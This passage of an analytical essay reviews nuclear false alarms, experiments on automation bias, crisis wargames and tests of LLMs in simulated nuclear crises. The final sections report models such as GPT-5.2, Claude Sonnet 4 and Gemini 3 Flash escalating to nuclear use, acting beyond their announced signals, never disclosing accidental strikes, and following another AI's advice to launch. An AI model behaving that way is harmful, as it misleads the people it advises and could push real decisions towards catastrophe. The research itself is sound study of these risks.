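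None of these incidents led to nuclear war, but five good outcomes are weak evidence about the risk. Even if each had carried a 45 percent chance of war, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of avoiding war in all five. The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If one of the incidents had ended in a general nuclear war, there might be no historians left to study it, so anyone who studies the record is bound to find that the safeguards held.

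The list is incomplete as well. NORAD kept no record of false messages from faulty computers before June 1980, though its spokesmen guessed at two or three a year. The public did not learn of a six-second alarm on 28 May 1980, caused by the same fault as the June ones, until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo about it in 2012. Much less is known about alarms in China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The known cases are probably also skewed towards dramatic ones, since a man who defies a computer is more likely to be the subject of a film than a crew that waits for data from a second radar.

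Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, studied the American alarms as "normal accidents", which complex systems occasionally produce however careful people are. He argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that the result might have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. This is plausible, since a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles in March 1980 had led to a threat assessment conference on its own. Sagan also thinks officials avoided learning from the alarms by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape. This is a little harsh on the engineers, since the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* credits NORAD with building a separate test site and adding error checks to its messages. But those repairs, like the new test rules after November 1979, dealt with the faults that had just occurred.

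Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that officials and scholars overestimate how well governments controlled past nuclear crises, and that luck partly explains how those crises ended. His argument is strongest where a good result depended on something nobody had planned, such as the gap in the intelligence Perroots received. It applies less well to the American false alarms, in which several groups had separate data and a procedure for comparing it.

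Those alarms are the best evidence here for human judgement, although they required the least heroism. The officers didn't need unusual bravery or wisdom, because anyone could see that the radar screens were empty. Petrov had less evidence, but other people would have checked his answer. Perroots had neither clear evidence nor guidance, and another officer in his job could have recommended a higher alert without breaking any rule.

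## Experiments on whether people overrule a machine's advice

The officers who dismissed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check other sensors, which showed nothing. Too few such alarms have occurred to show how often a crew with less clear evidence would accept a machine's mistake. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which people receive advice that is sometimes wrong, and counted how often they follow it. These experiments measure automation bias (following wrong advice against the evidence) and, less reliably, algorithm aversion (rejecting right advice).

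### Friend or foe

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest of these experiments, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at a picture of an aeroplane and used a short list of identifying features to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more in which part of the plane was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

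In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and participants could keep their first answer or change it. The teammate was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Some teammates had supposedly been tested extensively, while others were still in training. Their advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The human analyst persuaded more people than the algorithm when both were well tested, but the algorithm persuaded more when both were half-tested.

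Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer when the advice came from an algorithm. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot have learned its limits.

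The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks. The fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean that experts made fewer mistakes or that they accepted fewer corrections. More encouragingly, when people who had done badly in practice changed their answers on an algorithm's advice, the share of changes that were correct rose with their background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. But few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

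Most participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Deferring to an algorithm is hard to call bias when the person is more or less guessing. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers on an algorithm's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. A trained warning officer should depend less on advice than most of this sample did, at least while the officer can still read the sensor data.

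### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

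Each person again did ten timed trials, five easier and five harder, and each trial fell into one of nine conditions. Eight of these combined the source of the advice (human or AI), the amount of testing (extensive or unfinished) and the accuracy of the advice (right or wrong). In the ninth, the team could not reach the participant, who got no advice and no chance to change the answer.

Cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. They were more willing to change when the adviser had been well tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference. Neither the testing nor the type of adviser affected how willing the young members of the public were to change their answers.

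Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier trials with AI advice, because in the harder ones a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to check.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these trials | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Did not follow right advice, share of all these trials | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |
| Followed wrong advice, share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

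The first row understates how common automation bias was, because it appears to include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The last row counts only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences in AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. By that measure, the public followed wrong advice almost one time in five and the cadets about one time in twelve. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 percent.

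The second row is misleading in the other direction. About half of the advice was right, so a rate of 45 percent of all trials would mean that people rejected about nine in ten pieces of good advice. The figure probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer, so their finding that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups is weakly supported. The real rate is worth knowing because rejecting good advice can also kill people, as it did when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

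### Whether training made the difference

The experiment compared people who had chosen and been admitted to a military academy with people who had not, and the two groups differed in many ways. It did not train anyone, although the news site Defense One covered it under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

Cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 percent for the public. They scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, and more of them studied science or engineering. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI chatbots had become familiar. The adjusted figures account for some of these differences, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill.

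Training remains a reasonable explanation. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they seem to have absorbed both interest and caution. A larger share of cadets than of the public found AI exciting, but cadets on balance disagreed that it was more accurate than humans, while the public on balance agreed. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some cadets to a course on AI errors, then testing them against cadets who had not taken it.

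The regression also gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI prevents errors. After accounting for group, it showed that people's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. However, it tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed the curve that Horowitz and Kahn had found. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

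### Soldiers who distrust the machine

Other military experiments have found that people trusted the machine too little, or that it did not influence them as expected. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the University of Haifa law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Its abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), says they built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments.

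*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limits.

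The result is good reason to doubt that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would catch its mistakes. Someone could trust the human officer more than the machine and still trust both too much. More information could raise approval of bad strikes as well as good ones, although according to the abstract, explanations led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

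For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in Australia in the position of a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of a stranger approaching and could shoot by clicking a mouse. The stranger might be carrying a rifle or only a camera. Some clips had labels like those an AI vision system would produce, and some of the labels were wrong.

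The labels, right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues think this may be because they had warned participants that labels could be inaccurate, or because people trust their own eyes more than a machine. With only 81 participants, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect.

If people do trust their own eyes, the experiment can show less about missile warning, because a president cannot look at a missile the way a gunner can look at the stranger's hands. Even a warning officer has only data that a machine has already processed. The nearest equivalent to looking directly is a second sensor on a separate display.

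The most senior participants were students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, many of them officers with decades of service. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed them about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology. He varied nine features of the technology and its results, such as its accuracy, its independence from human control and the number of civilians killed.

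On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with people. High civilian casualties lowered trust to 0.47. International regulation raised trust, but adoption of the same technology by China or Russia had no clear effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that rivalry makes officers trust AI more, though officers who fear falling behind might still want to field a system they distrust. Lushenko's survey measured attitudes, so it does not show whether officers who say they distrust autonomous systems would notice a wrong recommendation in practice.

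### A Petrov-like situation

Only one of these experiments used a nuclear crisis as its scenario. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave 113 people five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning signs. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and to decide whether to strike first.

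Tao divided the participants into three groups. One had no AI advice. The other two also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from an LLM trained on military data, which Tao had manipulated. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI proved reliable all four times for one of the groups that had its advice, but for the other it once gave an obviously excessive estimate for a low-risk situation.

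The test came in the fifth crisis, when the warning signs did not suggest high risk but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI had failed once | 9.1% |

Four good forecasts from the AI more than tripled the share of participants who started a nuclear war against the evidence in front of them. Across the crises, participants tended to launch once they thought an attack was more than about 61 percent likely, so anyone who simply adopted the AI's estimate was already above that threshold.

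The experiment was small, however. It divided 113 people into three groups, so the percentages correspond to about 11 launches in the reliable group and three or four in each of the others. Participants faced only one test crisis, and 68 percent of them reported no significant relevant expertise. Nobody received advice from a human expert, so Tao could not rule out that people would have deferred just as much to a respected analyst. The task also differed somewhat from Petrov's, since participants made the president's decision as well as his.

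Perhaps the most useful result is that people who had seen the AI make one bad mistake launched about as rarely as those who had never had its advice. This suggests that early-warning crews should see their software fail in training. But ignoring the AI was the sensible response in the test crisis, so Tao's test could not distinguish good judgement from blanket distrust. It also did not measure whether people would accept a correct warning after seeing a false one, which crews need to do.

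Tao gave the same crises to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten runs for each model in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. After reliable advice, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its output described the warning signs as alarming and did not mention the AI's advice. These models are now very old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the results illustrate why one AI system may be a poor check on another if it is given the other's answer.

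### When the machine is nearly always right

Tao's result fits an older finding cited by Kahn and colleagues. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking takes effort, and people have less reason to keep doing it the longer they go without finding a mistake.

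This creates a problem for missile warning, where everyone wants the software to be as accurate as possible. Suppose a system makes one error in 100 assessments and its operators let 5 percent of those errors through. One assessment in 2,000 is then an uncaught error. If engineers cut the system's errors to one in 1,000, but the operators relax and let 60 percent of them through, the rate of uncaught errors rises slightly, to about one in 1,700. If the operators let only 30 percent through, it falls to about one in 3,300.

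Up to a point, better software can therefore make the arrangement safer even if people watch it less closely. The figures in this example are invented, and none of these experiments measured how fast vigilance falls as accuracy rises. The example also treats all errors alike, but a very reliable system's remaining errors may be the ones that most resemble a real attack, which a tired officer would find hardest to catch.

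The aircraft experiments largely avoided this problem because their advice was wrong about half the time. Participants did not know this, but they also had no long run of good advice to make them complacent. In this respect, Tao's small study was closer to the real situation than the much larger ones.

### What the tasks leave out

Real nuclear stakes could make people more careful. Tao notes that people may think harder when a mistake could start a war, and that leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. The Israeli participants were most sceptical of the AI when a strike would do the most collateral damage.

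An officer asked to approve an air strike can usually wait, and waiting seems the cautious choice. After a missile warning, however, waiting may mean losing the country's silo-based missiles if the attack is real. An officer determined to avoid a catastrophe might check the software's warning more carefully, or might pass it on at once for fear of missing a real attack. Experiments on ordinary targeting cannot show which reaction would be more common.

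The effect of fatigue is easier to predict. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and Lushenko acknowledges that his own survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. Tao expects stress, complexity and time pressure to increase automation bias. Tao's participants could review all the evidence, but a real system might process thousands of indicators, too many for a crew to check.

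Hierarchy was also missing, since participants answered for themselves, with no commander waiting for a report and no colleague to object. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and then even an unbiased officer would pass on its mistakes. The duty officer who alerted the bombers in June 1980 was also following instructions. Blame matters too, because following a machine can spread responsibility for a bad outcome, as Dobos and colleagues describe, whereas an officer who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has nobody to share the blame with.

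The experiments probably differ most from real warning work in how long people use the machine. Participants used it for a few minutes, but a warning crew might work with one for years without a single attack. That would encourage errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Psychologists distinguish these from errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. These experiments did not test omissions. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them, because participants who got no advice had no chance to revise their answers. In a warning centre, an omission would mean that the software missed a real launch and the crew, used to getting no alerts, did not check the sensor data themselves.

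## Crisis games and surveys on how people respond to automation

The experiments on automation bias tested how people respond to a machine on their own side. The arguments about rivalry also depend on how people respond to an adversary's machine, or to an attack that could cut them off from their own weapons. Researchers have studied these responses using surveys and crisis games, in which players act as a government in an invented emergency.

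### A nuclear threat with no human behind it

Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether an automated threat is harder to defy, as Schelling's logic of commitment implies. Their participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack his troops there with missiles or strike aircraft, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignores the warning. In one variant Putin would make the decision himself, and in the other an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft.

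Members of the public read only one of the two nuclear threats. Members of parliament (MPs) read both, in random order.

The open nuclear threat clearly changed people's views, whether a person or a machine would carry it out. In the first public sample, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. The added effect of automation is less clear.

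| Sample | Did automation make the threat more credible? | Did it make people more willing to yield? | Did it raise the expected risk of an accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No (0.6 points) | Yes, by about 9 points | Not significantly |

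Respondents in the first sample read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might have an override. Respondents in the second public sample still found the automated threat more credible, but they were not significantly more willing to yield to it.

The MPs' answers fit the commitment argument badly. According to that argument, people yield to an automated threat because they believe it. The MPs were more willing to yield to the automated threat, but their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was just under 40 percent for both threats. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would then be easier to justify to voters. The increase in willingness to yield was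 also small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The test appears to have been one-sided, and the effect might not have been significant in a two-sided test. Schwartz and Horowitz call their evidence for automation "somewhat inconsistent" and conclude from the MPs' answers on credibility that the incentive to automate is limited.

Nuclear threats also provoked a backlash against Russia. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for a large rise in defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly add to this backlash, perhaps because people were already so alarmed. A leader who had decided to make an open nuclear threat could therefore automate it with little further backlash, at least from the British public.

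Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which removed the usual doubt about whether it was. The surveys measured only how the target of a threat responds, so they can show what a leader might gain from automation but not whether a leader would choose it.

### Guessing at a rival's algorithms

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They acted for "Green State", a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, "Purple State". One randomly chosen group knew how Purple State's AI capabilities compared with Green State's, and the other did not.

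Purple State followed a script that escalated the crisis regardless of what the players did. It began with a standoff, moved to limited missile strikes against the ally, and ended with large conventional strikes that also hit Green State's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields.

Knowing what the rival's AI could do made little difference. In the first round, players each picked three responses from a list of 24, and the groups did not differ significantly in the kind or severity of response they chose. Their later estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation were also similar. In the third round, however, players who did not know the AI's capabilities chose heavier conventional strikes, hoping that a decisive blow would stop the war from growing.

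This exception could easily be chance. CSIS reported at least six comparisons, and even if knowledge of the rival's AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one significant result about 26 percent of the time. The null results are weak evidence too, because with about 15 people in a group only a very large effect would show up. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and a wider range of players, but 29 players are too few to support its conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it.

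The players' discussions are more useful than the statistics. Players worried that an automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance for preparations to attack, but they sent it anyway. Those who knew about the rival's AI wanted to disrupt the systems that supported its decisions, so that the rival could not retaliate at machine speed and people had time to respond. Others thought it was dangerous to cut the rival's communications, because its algorithms would then give advice based on old information. A war between two states with AI could go wrong in any of these ways even if neither state gave AI the authority to launch.

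### Governments that might lose control of their weapons

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the game that bears most directly on delegation, which had 580 players in 115 teams. The players included military officers, officials, academics and students, and 71 percent were American. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state whose equally powerful neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

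The researchers randomly varied which teams could attack a rival's nuclear command system. Some teams learned that the neighbour had a cyberweapon that would probably cut them off from their nuclear forces, and that there was no clear way to fix the weakness. Some had such a weapon themselves. Others had both the weapon and the weakness, or neither.

Fear for the command system did lead some teams to delegate. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" with the weakness turned to advance delegation or automation, but their article does not count them. It quotes the plans of four teams and a survey answer from a player in another:

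- One team gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour.
- Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, submarines included, could retaliate by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.
- A third planned to emphasise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces.
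- The fourth wanted to protect the command system by disabling it and moving to "an autonomous level".

Only the first of these plans is clear about who would decide. A missile site that can act "by itself" might be run by a computer or by a crew acting without orders. Ross Andersen's *Atlantic* article *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* is more definite. Schneider told him that players in many games wanted to automate launch completely and let algorithms decide when to retaliate. But the players typically did not specify how this would work, and it was unclear whether anyone could build such a system before the crisis ended. The games are good evidence that people under this kind of pressure think of automation, but poor evidence of what they would authorise if they had to specify the details.

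Some teams also hoped that delegation would deter the neighbour, because a cyberattack on the command system would no longer prevent retaliation. These teams wanted to announce the delegation, whereas Eisenhower and the Soviet leaders kept their arrangements secret.

The weakness did not make teams quicker to use nuclear weapons.

| Who could attack a command system | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
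|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

If the groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 30 teams, so the 21 percent is only about six teams. Even so, the pattern is the opposite of what a simple theory of fear would predict. Among players whose side alone was vulnerable, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

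Overconfidence seems to have been more dangerous. In the second scenario, 82 percent of teams with the cyberweapon used it when their neighbour had none, and 92 percent used it when their neighbour had the same weapon. Many combined it with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means. Slightly more than 30 percent of the teams without a cyberweapon included one in their plans anyway.

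Together these results suggest how rivalry could lead to delegation. One state finds a way to disable another's command system and is tempted to use it. The other fears this and gives launch authority to people or machines that the attack cannot reach. Each is then exposed to the other's mistakes. The pressure would be weaker in practice if no single cyberattack could disable the whole system. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a worst case, and say that such an attack is unlikely to be possible except against a highly centralised system with very few backups. Schneider (2026) has since argued that highly centralised command systems can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

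### Keeping a person in the loop

Schneider's later games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution gave players an AI weapon of their own. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes one game with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a standoff between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and had to recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon.

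The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. In the second move, the president used the weapon whatever the teams had advised, and it killed Chinese militia members by mistake. The teams' responses then depended on whether China tried to escalate or to keep the status quo.

Accuracy made no difference, which is a little worrying because an adviser ought to be more willing to use a weapon that makes fewer errors. Perhaps the teams had views about human control that no accuracy figure would change, or paid the figure little attention. With only 48 teams, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect.

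In a version from autumn 2025, American participants played Chinese military leaders. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing it with congressional-style staffers and China specialists in Washington. The AI system could coordinate the defences of a whole naval force and respond to an attack faster than a person could, but it had reached only 95 percent accuracy in tests and had never been used in combat. Every group kept the system in a mode that required human approval before firing, no matter how dangerous the crisis became.

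The participants refused to give up the final decision even though speed offered an obvious military advantage. In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American soldiers, so the game could not show whether the person in the loop would have caught the error.

These players risked losing some ships, whereas the teams that delegated in the cyber game risked losing the use of their entire nuclear arsenal. This difference fits Horowitz's thesis that states take greater risks with automation when they doubt they could retaliate. But the games also differed in their players, weapons and when they were played, so this is only weak evidence.

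### What a game is evidence of

Games have some advantages over surveys. Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their cyber game with an identical survey and found that 97.5 percent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 percent of survey participants. Games can also show how a group restrains its members. One head of government in the cyber game pushed for nuclear use, and the rest of the cabinet overruled and "impeached" the player. A survey of individuals would have recorded that player's support for nuclear war but not the cabinet's response.

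*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) argues for experimental games, which are simple enough to repeat dozens or hundreds of times while changing one thing, such as whether the players have AI support. According to the paper, this lets researchers trace cause and effect in a way that a traditional military game, played once with great realism, does not. A single run can still be a useful warning against easy assumptions. For example, in a replay of a Stanford game about Taiwan, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team threatened force and launched cyberattacks, while the AI recommended more defensive moves.

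Even many more runs of the games would not show how often governments would make the same choices in real crises. In the cyber game's second scenario, 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons, but that is not the chance that a government would do so in a similar crisis. The designers chose how severe the threat was and what the players knew. The neighbour never responded to a team's plan, so a team that announced automatic retaliation did not face the consequences. Players had about three hours in total, whereas a government would need to build and test an automated launch system long before switching it on.

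The games offer little direct evidence that pursuing parity leads to delegation, because none of them varied whether the rival was ahead in AI or in speed of decision. CSIS compared a known capability with an unknown one. In the cyber game, the team that delegated retaliation to its commanders did so because it feared it would be unable to retaliate. It had the same cyberweapon as its neighbour, so parity did not remove its reason to delegate.

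A better test would offer every team a working automated launch system, tell some teams that their rival has turned on its system, and count how many teams turn on theirs.

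## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also run crisis games in which LLMs make the decisions. Payne notes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that nobody proposes letting LLMs make nuclear decisions. But an LLM could draft a president's briefing or suggest options, so it matters whether these models lean towards escalation and whether they give consistent advice.

The best-known early tests date from 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of invented nations. All five escalated in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national-security experts who had played their Taiwan game. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and made different choices when details of the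 scenario changed.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The fictional leaders resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. One is a young, Harvard-educated president with far more nuclear weapons, and the other is an unpredictable party leader with a much larger army.

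On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (its signal) and privately chose what it would do (its action). Both sides moved at the same time. A model could bluff, but its opponent could compare its recent signals with its actions.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each option a number, which the models did not see. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven more ran from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The nuclear options began at 125, where a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. At 450 it fires a tactical nuclear weapon at a military target, at 850 it threatens major cities, and at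 1,000 it attacks the enemy's capital and population.

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows how many of them reached each level.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 14 (100%) | 14 (100%) | 13 (93%) |
| Tactical use or higher (450+) | 12 (86%) | 11 (79%) | 9 (64%) |
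| Strategic threat or higher (850+) | 9 (64%) | 4 (29%) | 5 (36%) |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) |

Claude's signals were reliable when little was at stake. Below level 200, its action matched its signal 84 percent of the time. Between levels 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, so its opponents could learn little from what it announced.

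### What the 95 percent figure means

The most quoted number from the tournament, 95 percent, is easy to misread because Payne uses it for two different results. In 95 percent of the games (20 of 21), both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which is the result in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, so the models did more than make threats. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes him as saying that the models cross the nuclear threshold "routinely".

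The second figure counts games in which at least one side reached level 450 or higher. The one exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. The figure slightly overstates nuclear use because it includes levels 850 and 950, at which a state only threatens or prepares a strategic strike. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so nuclear weapons may have been used in fewer than 20 games.

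A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that actions at level 450 or above made up at most 11 percent of any model's choices, so neither figure means that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of their decisions. Three of the 21 games reached all-out nuclear war, and a model deliberately chose it in only one.

### Accidents

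Gemini made that choice on turn 4 of a scenario about fear of a first strike. According to the briefing, the opponent might launch within hours, failing to act first meant "certain destruction", and success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini followed the logic of its briefing, but Claude, given the same scenario, began by returning its forces to their starting positions because its intelligence reports might be wrong.

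The other two all-out wars resulted from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at level 125 or above, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725) in the other, and both times the program replaced its choice with an attack on the enemy's population.

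The LessWrong critic fairly objects that the accidents always made the crisis worse, and that Payne's totals count them as the models' own behaviour. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, yet the totals show it reaching that level twice. Accidents may also have pushed some sides over the tactical threshold, since there were 46 accidents in 18 games.

Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. The program prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. When a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, Kennedy considered that the attack might have been unauthorised. The models' failure to consider that an attack might be unintended is more worrying than the two accidental wars, which depended on a random number.

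### Deadlines and concessions

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a fixed deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The deadline made little difference to how far Claude and Gemini escalated on average, but it greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached level 450 on one of the six sides it played and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level on all eight sides it played and won six times.

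If the sides were independent, chance would produce a split this lopsided only about 3 times in 1,000. But the deadline games also had different stories, some about national survival, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

A model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline might therefore give much more aggressive advice to a president with seven minutes to decide. However, a side that strikes on the known last turn of a game never suffers the retaliation, while a real leader would have to face what came next. Two of Payne's games ended with nuclear strikes exactly at the deadline.

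No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Kennedy and Khrushchev, on whom the fictional leaders seem to be based, ended the Cuban missile crisis by trading concessions.

The rules made a trade like the removal of missiles from both Cuba and Turkey hard to reach. On each turn, the side that chose the higher escalation level gained territory in proportion to the gap, and the other side lost that territory. A mutual withdrawal would have had no value in this scoring. It is still striking that the models didn't make even symbolic concessions, but a player trying to win had no reason to offer any.

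### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test, in which the models had no score to win. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios for a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Of these, 76 were about escalation, and the rest covered arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop other states from getting them. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences to raise the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses.

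In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and Zhipu's GLM most often, in 23 percent. Nearly all of the models' nuclear choices were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

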